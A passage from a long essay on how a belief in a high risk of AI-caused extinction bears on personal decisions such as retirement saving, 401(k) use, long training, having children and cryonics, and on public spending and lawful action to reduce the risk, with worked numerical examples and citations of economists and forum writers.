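A 10% risk of extinction makes hardly any difference to saving at either value of γ, but at high risks γ matters much more. With a 10% chance of survival, the last dollar saved must be worth ten times as much in old age as it would if spent now. If γ is 1, a survivor values a dollar that highly only when living on a tenth of present spending, so the person saves $9 and spends $91. If γ is 3, a survivor values a dollar that highly when living on 46% of present spending, so the person saves $32.

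The person with γ = 3 still responds to the risk, planning to live on $68 now and $32 later instead of $50 in each period. They don't save even less because the second period might happen, and living on $9 would be miserable. If the hazard behind a stated 90% continues for thirty years, the chance of survival is 0.1%, and the share saved falls to 9% when γ is 3 and to about 0.1% when γ is 1.

It is hard to say which column describes real people. In this model, γ measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike variation in their standard of living over time, though a person can dislike one much more than the other. Economists had not agreed on a value when Slemrod wrote, so he tried values equivalent to a γ of 1, 2 and 5.

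Slemrod's own example is a little more realistic. Each period lasts about thirty years, savings double from one to the next, people are somewhat impatient, and they earn four fifths of their lifetime income in the first. He calculates that a rise of 20 percentage points in the chance of dying in a nuclear war before the second period lowers the saving rate by 6.2 points when γ is 1, by 3.9 when it is 2 and by 1.5 when it is 5. He used an approximation for small risks, and solving his model exactly gives falls of 6.7, 3.2 and 1.3 points, from starting rates of 29%, 22% and 19%. Even when γ is 1, the added risk therefore reduces saving by less than a quarter.

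Slemrod's model also fixes the age at which people stop working. He acknowledged that the threat of war might lead people to plan to retire earlier or to build a bomb shelter, and that either response could offset the fall in saving. For example, a 40-year-old who fears extinction in the 2040s might want to retire at 50 to have a few free years first, which would require saving a lot over the next decade.

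### When survivors are rich anyway

Elon Musk thinks savings will stop being useful, even to people who survive. In January 2026 he said on a podcast that people should not worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away. He said "it won't matter" because AI and robots will have ended scarcity by then. Musk admitted that he was more optimistic than most, and nearly all financial professionals give the opposite advice (Fortune, 2026).

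A saved dollar does no good if everyone dies or if everyone becomes rich, so the *s* in the saving rule should be the chance of surviving *and* still needing the money. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to extinction, 60% to abundance for all, and 30% to a future in which people still live off their savings. Then *s* is 0.3, and the share saved is 23% when γ is 1 and 40% when γ is 3. If they counted only the risk of extinction, *s* would be 0.9 and those shares would be 47% and 49%. Someone with the same γ who considers extinction impossible and abundance 70% likely should save the same share as the first person, because their *s* is also 0.3.

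If Musk is certain of abundance, his advice on pensions should be the same whether the risk of extinction is zero or the 20% he has mentioned. Few people have good reason to be that certain. Musk will also be comfortable if his forecast is wrong, whereas a cleaner who followed his advice might be destitute at 70.

Jeff Kaufman, in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), describes people who avoid retirement accounts because they think things will most likely go either so well that they will not need the money or so badly that everybody dies. He replies that even for unusually optimistic or pessimistic people, the chance of wanting money in old age is large enough to plan for. The table above supports his conclusion unless that chance is very small or γ is low.

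The two futures do differ in what they imply about spending now. One person who replied to Annapurna argued that there is no point in hurrying through a list of lifetime ambitions unless superintelligence will take away the chance to fulfil them. Someone who expects extinction has reason to take a trip to Patagonia soon, while someone who expects abundance can put it off, because it will be just as enjoyable later and easier to afford.

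### When survivors lose their wages

AI might also make the world much richer without making most people richer. In that case the danger can be a reason to save more.

Suppose that the person with $100 also expects to earn $60 in the second period. With no risk of extinction, they would save $20 and have $80 to spend in each period. A 50% risk would cut their saving to $11 if γ is 3, and to nothing if γ is 1. Now suppose they also come to believe that AI will have taken their job if people survive. They would then expect no income in the second period, as in the worked example, and should save $44 if γ is 3 or $33 if γ is 1. Both amounts are more than the $20 they would have saved with no risk of extinction and a job in the second period.

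*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a whole economy around this fear. In the model, all households know that transformative AI may arrive, but not when. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI takes over all human labour at once. The wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. In the main version of the model, households receive this income in proportion to their wealth on the day AI arrives.

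A dollar saved before that day therefore earns a normal return plus a share of the income that used to be other people's wages. Maresca solved the model with two sets of forecasts for the arrival of AI, one based on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on the forecasting site Metaculus. In both, saving started at about 80% of economic output, and competition for the AI income pushed the one-year interest rate from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. When Maresca instead gave every household an equal share of that income, saving was negative for the first 5 to 12 years, because households expected to be far richer later and ran down their capital.

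In the model, the competition is self-defeating because all the households start with the same wealth and save the same amount, so none of them gets ahead. They would all be better off if they could agree to save less. That result depends partly on Maresca's assumption that saving doesn't affect when AI arrives. If people's savings paid for data centres that made the 30% growth start sooner, the extra saving would not be entirely wasted.

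Maresca calls the saving rates extreme and expects that borrowing limits, differing beliefs and a more gradual arrival of AI would lower them, so the 80% figure shouldn't be taken as advice. The effect also depends entirely on income from AI being distributed according to wealth, and a government could distribute it differently. But the direction of the effect is plausible for anyone who lives on a salary, and it matches the reply to Annapurna about staying out of a permanent underclass.

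Maresca's model leaves out extinction, but Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) includes both dangers. In its main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but also halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25%. With Chen's assumed γ of 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before. By the test in the first section, a dollar that keeps its value through the leap is worth saving for that event unless the leap has more than a 68% chance of killing everyone.

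Chen's paper is about what such a household should own. Shares in AI companies would rise just when the household's wages fell, so they serve as partial insurance, and investors will pay extra for them. A risk of extinction makes that insurance less valuable, because it pays nothing if everyone is dead. AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface, where Chen admits that one of the paper's propositions is false. The false proposition is about households that want to block AI development, while the point about extinction follows directly from the paper's set-up.

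### Employer contributions and early withdrawal

The worked example also assumes that savers get no employer contributions and cannot touch their savings until old age. Neither is true of many workplace pensions. Many American employers add to what their staff pay into a 401(k), sometimes dollar for dollar. A full match doubles the later worth of a saved dollar from 1.25 to 2.5 for the comfortable saver of the first section, and raises that saver's limit from a 20% risk of extinction to 60%.

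Savers who can take the money out early have even less reason to refuse a match. The US government generally charges income tax plus an additional 10% on withdrawals before the age of 59½. Suppose a worker pays tax at 22%. If she takes $100 as ordinary wages, she keeps $78. If she pays it into her 401(k), gets a full match and withdraws everything early, she keeps $136 after tax and penalty. With a match of 50 cents on the dollar, she keeps $102. Even if she were certain the world would end in five years, she would have more money with either match than if she took the wages, provided the match was hers to keep and she could withdraw the money in time. Without a match she would keep $68, about an eighth less than if she had taken the wages.

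The IRS waives the 10% charge in many cases. Savers can take up to $5,000 for the birth or adoption of a child, and one emergency withdrawal a year of up to $1,000. People who leave their employer in or after the year they turn 55 can draw on that employer's plan. At any age, savers can arrange a series of substantially equal payments. First-time home buyers can take up to $10,000 from an individual retirement account (IRA), but not from a 401(k). The exception for terminal illness requires a doctor's certificate, so a high p(doom) does not qualify a saver for it.

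Kaufman's case for using these accounts focuses on the Roth 401(k). Its growth is tax-free, which he notes is worth more than it seems because the ordinary capital gains tax ignores inflation. An investor whose $100 turns into $200 while prices rise by half has gained only a third after inflation, but owes tax on the full $100 gain. Bankruptcy protection covers roughly the first $1.5 million, and someone who wins a lawsuit against the saver cannot take the 401(k). He also expects that when officials write new rules about who counts as having money, they will be less likely to count retirement accounts. That could matter a great deal to someone who expects to survive AI but lose their job to it, and who may need means-tested help.

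Kaufman cautions that some ways of withdrawing money require the employer's consent or are open only to people who have left the company, and that the accounts make little sense for money someone will need soon, such as a deposit on a house. The accounts let a pessimist save for old age without betting heavily on reaching it, but they do not change how much a pessimist should save overall.

### When the saver already has enough

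Money that a person already has weakens the case for saving and makes it much more sensitive to risk. Suppose that the person with $100 to divide has another $60 set aside for the second period, which will be there whatever happens to their job. If they save nothing more, they will spend $100 now and $60 later. Saving the first extra dollar makes sense only when

*s* > (60 / 100)^γ,

which means a risk of extinction below 40% if γ is 1, or below 78% if γ is 3. Someone with nothing set aside has no such cut-off. However high the risk, the rule always tells them to save at least a little, because a survivor with no money at all would value the first dollar enormously.

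If γ is 3, the person with $60 in reserve should add $11 at a 50% risk, compared with $20 at zero risk. The person with no reserve should save $44 instead of $50. The same belief should therefore reduce the first person's saving by almost half and the second person's by about an eighth. A person with $100 already in reserve would add nothing even at zero risk, given the patience this example assumes.

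Age has a similar effect. A 60-year-old with a full pension may be close to the cut-off, while a 25-year-old with student debts is nowhere near it. So among people who share a high estimate, established professionals have the best reason to stop saving, and young people mostly have reason to continue. But young people also have the longest wait until retirement, and if they think the hazard will continue for decades, their lower chance of surviving until then gives them a reason to save less.

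### What a pension contribution reveals

If a person keeps paying into a pension, this shows that they do not think extinction before old age is certain, but it often shows little else. Someone with no savings could put the risk at 90% and still contribute. If the person with $60 in reserve still saves, they must put the risk below 40% or 78%, depending on γ. If an employer matches every dollar, those limits rise to 70% and 89%.

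Retirement contributions can also stay steady while a person's total saving falls. In 2026, an employee can normally put up to $24,500 of pay into a 401(k), according to a November 2025 IRS announcement. An engineer who saves $40,000 a year might contribute the maximum and invest the rest in an ordinary account. If she became worried about AI and cut her saving to $25,000, it would make sense to keep making the full 401(k) contribution for its tax advantages and stop nearly all her contributions to the ordinary account. She would be saving over a third less, but her employer's records would show no change.

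Stopping contributions is no better evidence that someone expects extinction or abundance than continuing is that they don't. By the saving rule, a person with nothing set aside should stop only if they are almost certain of extinction or abundance. Someone with no savings who stops is much more likely to be short of cash. A wealthy person who stops may expect extinction or abundance, may be impatient, or may simply have enough.

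An observer can learn more from how much someone cuts their saving than from whether they contribute, but still cannot infer a single probability of extinction. If the person in the worked example lowers their saving from $50 to $44, the implied risk of extinction is 50% when γ is 3 and 21% when γ is 1. To choose between those figures, the observer would need to know how badly the saver would mind being poor in old age. The observer would also need to know what the saver expects to live on in 2056 if humanity survives.

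## Children, training and very long lives under a risk of extinction

The savers in the previous section expected an ordinary old age if humanity survived. Some people who think AI will probably kill everyone soon expect to live much longer than that if it spares humanity, because they think it would then cure ageing. In *Mourning a life without AI*, Nikola Jurkovic considers it more likely than not that AI will kill every human within 20 years, but he also calculates that his expected lifespan is in the billions of years. Both can be true because an expected lifespan is an average over all outcomes, and even a modest chance of an enormously long life raises the average.

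### A short median and a long mean

Take someone who sees a 60% chance of dying in a catastrophe within ten years, after five years on average, and a 40% chance of living another 1,000 years. Their mean remaining lifespan is

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 403 years.

If people expect a 60% chance of extinction within a decade and no further risk for centuries, their survival curve (the probability, for each future year, that the catastrophe has not happened by then) falls to 40% within the decade and then stays flat. Their median remaining lifespan, the point by which they are as likely as not to have died, is under ten years. If the catastrophe is equally likely at any time in the decade, the median is about eight years and four months.

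*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, a pseudonymous post from 2023, describes a simulation of such a split future for an American born in 2001. The writer combined US mortality tables, Metaculus forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, and personal guesses about the danger. The simulation gave a 35% chance of dying because of AGI, a 43% chance of living to see ageing solved, and a 22% chance of dying in some other way. When the writer instead assumed a later arrival and a 15% danger that shrank to 1% by 2060, the chance of dying because of AGI fell to between 1% and 4% for most people. The writer also assumed, "without much thinking", that survivors had an 80% chance of eventually solving ageing, typically within a few years. A commenter called such speed almost certainly impossible, because experiments on ageing require waiting for people to age.

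Mean lifespan is especially sensitive to guesses about the far future. If the 1,000 years in the example become 10,000, the mean rises to 4,003 years and the median does not change. *How much should we value life?* considers what an average of 10,000 years would imply for driving, Covid precautions and cryonics. In a reply to the post, one reader objected that anyone could justify almost any precaution by picking a large enough number, such as 100 trillion years. The reader thought people are more likely to discount the future, which keeps the total finite.

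Discounting can reverse the comparison with an ordinary life:

| Discount rate | 60% chance of death within ten years, 40% chance of 1,000 more | 50 more years for certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 403 years | 50 years |
| 1% | 43 years | 39 years |
| 5% | 11 years | 18 years |

With no discounting, a one-in-a-million risk of dying on the road takes about three and a half hours off the first person's expected life and only 26 minutes off the second's. The first person, who expects catastrophe, should therefore drive more carefully. At a 5% discount rate, the first person has less to lose than the second and can be less careful. Jurkovic doesn't seem to value his own life by its expected length. He writes that he would be very scared to press a button that had a 60% chance of killing him and a 15% chance of giving him billions of years in a utopia.

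Some plans can allow for both an early death and a very long life. At 31, Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts Maresca used, estimated a one in six chance that she would die because of AI before turning 40. In *Til death or the Singularity*, she writes that if she survives, she will probably have the option of a vastly longer and stranger life. She thinks it silly to promise now to stay married through what could be millions of years of change. She suggests that couples instead vow to stay together until death or the Singularity, the burst of AI-driven progress she expects within about a decade.

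### Playing to your outs

Some people argue that we should plan for the survival case, meaning the outcomes in which the catastrophe does not happen within the planning period, because if everyone dies, it won't matter what anyone saved or learned. They are applying a rule that card players call "playing to your outs", which is used for hands they will probably lose. If only one card can save the game, players should act as if that card will come next, because nothing they do will help if it doesn't.

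The comparison with cards fails in one respect. A card player who cares only about winning gets nothing from the early rounds of a lost game, but people get something from the years before a catastrophe. A plan that makes those years worse harms people, even if nobody survives the catastrophe.

Let a plan cost *c* in every case and pay *B* only if the world survives. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the plan is worth doing when

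(1 − *p*) × *B* > *c*, that is, when *p* < 1 − *c*/*B*.

This is the first section's rule for a saved dollar, with *B*/*c* in place of *r*. If *c* is 1 and *B* is 5, the break-even risk is 80%, so going ahead is worthwhile for someone who puts the risk at 60% but not for someone who puts it at 90%.

If people should always plan as if the world will survive, *p* would make no difference. It makes almost none when a plan takes very little money or effort. If renewing a licence costs a nurse $100 and would gain her $10,000 if the world survives, she should renew at any risk below 99%. *p* also makes no difference when the alternatives are equally burdensome and bring benefits only if the world survives. A student choosing between two equally long and tedious courses should pick the one that leads to the better job, however likely extinction is.

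The argument fails when the alternative is to enjoy something now, although following it may still do little harm. Suppose someone has $2.5 million to spend over 50 years, earns no interest, is not impatient, and has a γ of 1. They believe that the world will either end in exactly five years or be safe. If they plan only for survival, they spend $50,000 a year. At a 50% risk, this is a tolerable shortcut. The best plan is to spend about $91,000 a year for five years and $45,000 a year after that, but switching to it is worth only as much to them as a 3% rise in spending. At a 90% risk, planning only for survival is a serious mistake, because the best plan is to spend about $263,000 a year for five years and $26,000 a year after that, and switching to it is worth as much as a 77% rise.

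*When you plan according to your AI timelines*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether to plan for the median future or for the one in which researchers succeed in making AI safe. One person replied that using the median outcome is a mistake, because a 10% chance that a new pandemic will be extremely lethal is no reason to ignore it or to assume that everyone will die tomorrow. The break-even rule lets a person prepare for more than one outcome.

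The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a reason to think that *c* is smaller than it looks in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. He considers it very likely that AGI, if built reasonably soon, will wipe out everything of value, yet he advises readers to go on living a normal life. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a day, a week or perhaps a month, but then feels empty, and even the most alarming forecasts he has seen leave years to fill. He also expects people who are unprepared for a normal future to feel stressed about it now, so preparing has some immediate benefit. He would still do the most important things on a bucket list early. Mowshowitz offers no data for these claims and allows that people differ. But if people lose only half as much as it seems by giving up present pleasures, the break-even risk in the example rises from 80% to 90%.

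### Long training

Jurkovic lists a long education, a new car and another pair of winter boots among the things that make much less sense if superintelligence arrives within ten years. The boots are the weakest example because they are useful from the first cold week, while a long education may not be useful until it is finished.

Suppose that training for a profession takes eight years, each of which costs one unit of enjoyment, and that the profession then provides one extra unit a year for 30 years. With *c* at 8 and *B* at 30, the break-even risk is about 73%. Someone who has only two years left to study gives up just two more units for the same reward, so the break-even risk rises to 93%. It takes much less optimism to finish a degree than to start one. (Both figures assume that any catastrophe comes after the training. If it came earlier, the student would have given up fewer years.)

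As with savings, the student benefits from the investment only if they survive and still have a use for it. If the student puts the risk of extinction at 20%, and the chance that AI will be doing the job by then if people survive at 70%, the chance of losing the reward is 76%. The eight-year course is then no longer worth starting, although a 20% risk of extinction alone would not have ruled it out.

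Fear of automation seems to have driven several of the decisions described in Marketplace's 2023 report *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*. Joshua Clymer had taken a year off after his second year at Columbia University and did not expect to return. He thought AI would very likely replace most jobs within two decades and saw no reason to spend two more years on a diploma. He also wanted to work on AI safety while he could still help, so his *c* included two years of work he thought urgent as well as two years of study.

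The economist Anton Korinek and his wife, Sharon, had decided not to save for their children's college education. The children were eight and six, and the couple expected AI to be smarter than most humans by the time the children grew up. They were taking an extra, very expensive holiday that year, partly with the money they were not saving for college. Their forecast is a good reason to avoid a college savings account, but a weaker reason to spend the money, because the children may need it more if AI makes a degree worthless by taking graduates' jobs.

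Planning to survive a catastrophe can also lead people to make unconventional choices. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace that he did not pay into his 401(k) because he wanted to be able to get at his money in an AI-enabled war or some other disaster.

### Cryonics

Cryonics companies freeze people after they die, in the hope that someone will one day be able to revive them. The customer pays now and gains only if civilisation survives, the company keeps the body frozen and revival proves possible. Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 that parents who could afford to sign their children up but did not were lousy parents. *Cryonics support is a cached thought?* recounts that he said less about cryonics as his estimate of the risk of extinction rose. The post argues that short timelines and high risk make cryonics less attractive, and asks why so few enthusiasts have publicly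 changed their minds.

The argument about risk is sound. If extinction becomes 60% likely instead of 10%, the chance of surviving to be revived falls by more than half. But a commenter on the post pointed out that short timelines also help, because a frozen body needs a stable society only until revival is possible. The shorter wait can offset the higher risk. If the company has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that both it and humanity last is about 33% over 100 years with a 10% risk of extinction, and about the same over 20 years with a 60% risk.

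It does so only for someone who is about to die. A healthy young person who expects either extinction or a cure for ageing within 20 years will probably never need to be frozen. In the 2023 simulation, the American born in 2001 had only a 10% chance of dying before AGI arrived. Another commenter ran a script that compares the costs and benefits of signing up, and assumed that by 2030 medicine would be extending lives as fast as people aged. The costs then outweighed the benefits at every age, even before the commenter added a 40% risk of extinction by 2035.

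One person suggested that pessimists could pay for cryonics with the money they no longer needed for retirement. Another commenter replied that a pension and cryonics are both useful only if the world survives. A high risk of extinction is therefore a reason to spend less on both and more on things that can be enjoyed soon, such as a holiday.

### Children

A child's life has value from the start. If *A* is the value of the years before any catastrophe, and *B* the further value if the world survives, having the child is worthwhile when

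*A* + (1 − *p*) × *B* > *c*.

If *c* is 1, *A* is 0.5 and *B* is 4.5, the break-even risk is 89%, compared with 80% when all five units of value depend on survival. If *A* is greater than *c*, having the child is worthwhile at any level of risk. Mowshowitz appears to hold something like this view. He thinks children make the world and their parents' lives better even if the world then ends, and would reconsider his advice only for a very few people uniquely placed to reduce the risk.

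Parents face a difficulty because the hardest years come first. One MIRI employee, who claimed to be among the world's most pessimistic forecasters, announced in an online discussion that they were having a child that year. The employee rejected the idea that children need hope for the future to enjoy childhood, and found it offensive. But they accepted that someone who thinks disaster may be two years away has a good reason not to spend those years pregnant or looking after a baby. In the formula, *A* may be smaller than *c* for the first few years and larger later.

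People also disagree about whether a short life is good for the child. In the comments on *Mourning a life without AI*, one opponent of having children argued that nobody sets out to have a child they know will die of cancer at ten, and that a child who learned of such a plan would feel like the victim of a cruel joke. Another person replied that they would want to have been born even if their parents had known they would die at ten. They also thought the cancer comparison was misleading, because a child who dies in a general extinction lives about as long as everyone else born that day. A father wrote that if the world ended tomorrow, he would still have loved his two years with his son. Part of this dispute is about whether being born can benefit someone who would otherwise never have existed. Someone who thinks it can't will leave the child's enjoyment out of *A* and *B* and count only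 what the parents and others gain.

Another commenter noted that about half of all children once died before the age of 15. If a 50% chance of losing a child were reason enough not to have one, the commenter argued, nobody should have had children until industrial times. But those parents could have several children and expect some to live. If four children each have a separate 50% chance of dying young, the chance that at least one grows up is about 94%. Having more children doesn't reduce a 50% risk of extinction in the same way, because extinction would kill all of them.

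Jurkovic does not expect to have children. He wrote that he had wanted to raise a family in a world like today's, but probably won't get to because of AI. A reader replied that Jurkovic should say he does not want to raise a family, since he very probably could have children and bring them up. Most of their disagreement was about the forecast. The reader thought the chance of AI killing his family within 20 years was far below 1%, while Jurkovic put his overall p(doom) at about two thirds. The rest of the disagreement was about what counts as raising a family. Jurkovic meant bringing up children to the age of 18, which he could not do if everyone died first. Another reader was put off having children by the thought of being unable to protect a baby from AI and having less time to work against the danger.

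One reader asked Jurkovic why he wouldn't wait to have children until AI had brought about a utopia. If surviving means living 1,000 years, a survivor loses very little by having put off parenthood for 15. Playing to your outs (planning for the scenarios in which you survive) would then favour waiting, although people usually cite it as a reason to carry on with ordinary plans. The case for having a child now depends on the value of the early years and on the chance that AI will neither kill people nor extend their fertile years.

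### Death was always certain

Many people who expect a catastrophe do not feel it has changed their situation much. Ozy Brennan's *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* introduces a magazine article based on interviews with people who expect superintelligence soon and are calm about it. One of them, Matthew Gray, described ageing as a terminal condition he was born with. He counts multiple sclerosis, which he developed later, as a second and AI as a third. He is not very worried about the multiple sclerosis, because he is fairly sure "the robots will kill me first".

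C. S. Lewis took a similar view of nuclear weapons. In *On Living in an Atomic Age* (1948), he pointed out that death was already certain before the bomb. When people asked how they should live under it, he was tempted to answer that they should live as they would have when plague struck London almost every year, or as they already did in an age of cancer and railway accidents. If the bomb was coming, he wanted people to be "doing sensible and human things" when it arrived, such as working, teaching, bathing the children and playing darts with friends. According to Kirkus Reviews, the essay goes on to reject hedonism.

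Brennan objected that an actuarial table showed a life expectancy of another 47 years, and that it would be upsetting to find out that only five were left. The interviewees thought this was naive, because a car accident, cancer or nuclear war could have ended Brennan's life early anyway. They admitted that the size of the risk mattered, and called AI a significantly worse version of a problem they already had.

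This is a reasonable way to stay calm, but it doesn't settle which plans to make. Everyone who trains as a doctor will die eventually, but the training is worth much less to someone with five years left than to someone with 47. Most of Lewis's examples, such as a game of darts, avoid this problem because they are worth doing for their own sake on the day. Teaching may depend on there being a future, and saving for a pension, which Lewis did not list, certainly does.

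Unlike the plague, extinction also leaves no one to inherit what people have made. One of Brennan's readers had taken comfort in the thought that people would remember their work, but the work seemed a bit pointless if AI was going to destroy everything people had made.

### Projects that need later generations

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues that this reader's reaction would be widespread. By "afterlife" he means the continuation of human life after one's own death. He asked his audience to imagine that they would live out a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after they died. He expected many projects to lose their appeal. Cancer researchers might stop, because a cure could be decades away, and even an immediate one would help people only briefly. Much political reform and construction would lose its point for the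 same reason. Artists would lose their future audiences, and people who keep up a tradition would have nobody to pass it on to. He also thought people would probably be less keen to have children.

The death of loved ones would explain much of the horror in that case, so Scheffler turned to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile and the last generation is growing old. Nobody has to die early, yet apathy spreads even to sex, and the narrator struggles to enjoy music, food and wine. Scheffler assumed only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, and he called this assumption the afterlife conjecture. He contrasted that reaction with the fact that everyone now alive will die, which nobody treats as a global emergency. He concluded that, in some respects, the arrival of future strangers matters more to people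 than their own survival.

Travis Timmerman's reply, *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, published in *Dialectica* in 2018, is about how people should react, not how they would. He accepts that cancer research would lose most of its value, but thinks that most people's careers and hobbies are mainly meant to benefit people who are already alive. In one of his examples, an artist is carving an ice sculpture that will melt by dawn when she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will see it that evening and enjoy it just as much, so Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken to value it less. He argues that people who did lose a project could find others as meaningful, though they would still be right to regret the loss. He compares them to a family who reach Paris to find that the Louvre has burned down and end up having a better holiday than planned. His argument is more convincing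 for someone choosing a career than for a researcher who has spent thirty years on one disease.

Mark Johnston, reviewing the published lectures in Boston Review, objected to the comparison between strangers and loved ones. He noted that the Big Bang was also necessary for everything people value, but nobody concludes that it matters more to them than their families. Scheffler had anticipated a version of this objection that used oxygen as its example. He replied that people care about the survival of humanity for its own sake, and would see its end as a reason why other things mattered less. Johnston also worried that if the value of each generation's life depends on the next generation, human life may resemble a Ponzi scheme, since there must eventually be a last generation.

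Scheffler's examples all involve certain extinction, while most forecasts in this debate leave some chance of survival. At a 20% risk of extinction, there is still an 80% chance that later generations will be alive to benefit from cancer research, and the break-even rule applies to that research as it does to a pension. If Scheffler is right that the prospect of extinction also spoils present pleasures, people would give up less by planning for the future, because the risk that makes a long project less likely to succeed would also make an expensive holiday less enjoyable.

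## When a high probability calls for action to reduce the risk

The plans discussed so far leave the probability of catastrophe, *p*, as it is. Campaigning, research and regulation are attempts to lower *p* itself, and what they achieve depends on how far they lower it:

expected gain = (reduction in *p*) × (value of what a catastrophe would destroy).

Suppose a nurse and a government official both put the risk of extinction at 20%. The official is drafting rules for AI companies, and an extra year of work would lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to 80,000 expected lives. If the nurse took a year off to campaign, she would lower the risk by only 1 in 100 billion, or 0.08 expected lives. If she saves even one life a year on her ward, she does more good by staying there. An official who put the risk at 1% but could also lower it by 1 in 100,000 would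 have just as strong a reason to act.

A very high *p* can even weaken the case for acting, because people who think catastrophe is almost certain usually think it is very hard to prevent. Suppose a campaign cuts the odds of catastrophe (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by 1%. This lowers *p* by about 0.25 percentage points for someone who starts at 50%, but by only about 0.01 points for someone who starts at 99% or 1%. The professor who told a festival audience that extinction was 99% likely may therefore have had less reason to join such a campaign than a listener who put the chance at 50%.

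Some efforts to reduce the risk may raise *p*. In a discussion of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter observed that many people trying to reduce the risk from AI say that others with the same aim are increasing it.

### What removing a 1% risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value that American agencies put on a life when they set safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head in the United States (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next two decades, that comes to $5,000 per person a year. Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective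 the spending is. He counts only people alive now. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

The effectiveness of the spending matters a great deal, because $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. In the main case of his March 2025 draft, Jones assumes that half of the 1% risk would remain however much was spent, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Optimal spending in his model is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. If the spending is only a fifth as effective, the optimal amount is zero, even though the risk is still 1%.

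The 15.8% looks too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a reduction worth only $25,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. Jones appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk but only one year when calculating the cost. If the risk were 10%, the same programme would be worth $250,000 per person, well above its cost. People who share Hubinger's estimate therefore have good reason to want very large public spending, provided that money can reduce the risk about as well as Jones assumes, which nobody has measured.

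In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner estimate how much a government that cared about everyone's welfare would pay to eliminate the risk of existential catastrophe from AI. Even at the low probabilities they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, it would pay at least 10% of consumption every year, forever. They put actual spending on AI safety at close to zero percent of GDP. The comparison shows how much eliminating the risk would be worth, but not that more spending could eliminate it.

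### Why individuals do little

Suppose all 340 million Americans accept that the risk is 10% and each pay $85,000 towards the programme. Each gets $250,000 worth of safety, so everyone is better off. Now suppose only one person pays. If the effect is proportional, that payment lowers the risk by one 340-millionth as much, which is worth less than a tenth of a cent to the person who paid. Someone who cared only about their own survival would refuse to pay, even if the risk were 90%.

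Governments usually use taxes to fund protection that everyone shares, such as armies and flood defences. The whole world would also share the benefit if AI companies slowed down, but the companies would bear the full cost. Jones expects the result to be inefficient without intervention, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

A person who cares about strangers should also count the benefit to them. The lone $85,000 payment is worth almost nothing to the payer but about $250,000 to all Americans together. Someone who states a high probability but gives no time or money may not believe the number. Or they may believe it but care mainly about themselves and their family, or know of no project that would work.

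### Would sincere believers break the law?

Some sceptics argue that anyone who truly expected AI to kill everyone would use violence to stop it. Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, reports that after Coxon's resignation some people refused to believe AI researchers for this reason. This is again an inference from inaction to disbelief, and here the action they expect of a believer is a serious crime.

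Yudkowsky replies in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that such crimes would not lower the risk. Many companies in several countries are working on the same technology, and they all want the same chips. If any one executive, researcher or company stopped, the others would carry on. Yudkowsky argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay the same outcome slightly, rather than save 5% of humanity. If the crimes do not reduce *p*, their expected gain is zero whether *p* is 10% or 99.9%.

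Individual violence to stop AI development could easily increase the risk. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that stops the development of more powerful AI, and this would need the support of governments and voters. He writes that movements lose public sympathy when they abandon their morals, and that nonviolent movements achieve their aims more often. He also points out that people who feared nuclear war after 1945 spent years building a coalition for international limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, and did not use violence to prove they were sincere. Yudkowsky accepts that states might have to enforce an AI treaty by force if diplomacy failed. He distinguishes this from individual violence because people can know the law in advance and avoid the penalty.

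These replies depend on facts about the AI industry and public opinion, and a critic can always imagine a case where those facts are different. Even then, many people would refuse to harm innocent people, because they think it wrong whatever good might come of it. Their refusal isn't evidence that they doubt the forecast, just as a surgeon who won't kill one patient to provide organs for five others still believes the five will die. There is also a practical reason to allow no exceptions, because someone convinced that the end is near and that only a crime can prevent it will find it hard to notice a mistake in their reasoning.

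### What people have given up

Lawful sacrifices are better evidence of belief. Soares took a large pay cut to work on the problem, as the first section described. Coxon's more recent case is in some ways clearer. He was 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry altogether. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees owned none of their shares until they had stayed for six. He therefore left with none, and told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

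Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, took the lost shares as a sign that Coxon meant what he said, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. He needed to work only two more months to get them, so leaving when he did suggests strong feelings about the work. But Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, so he still stood to gain if a company he accused of gambling with people's lives succeeded. Like Soares's pay cut, giving up the shares doesn't show how likely he thought extinction was, since someone who thought a private company had no right to impose even a 2% risk of extinction on everyone might have resigned on the same day.

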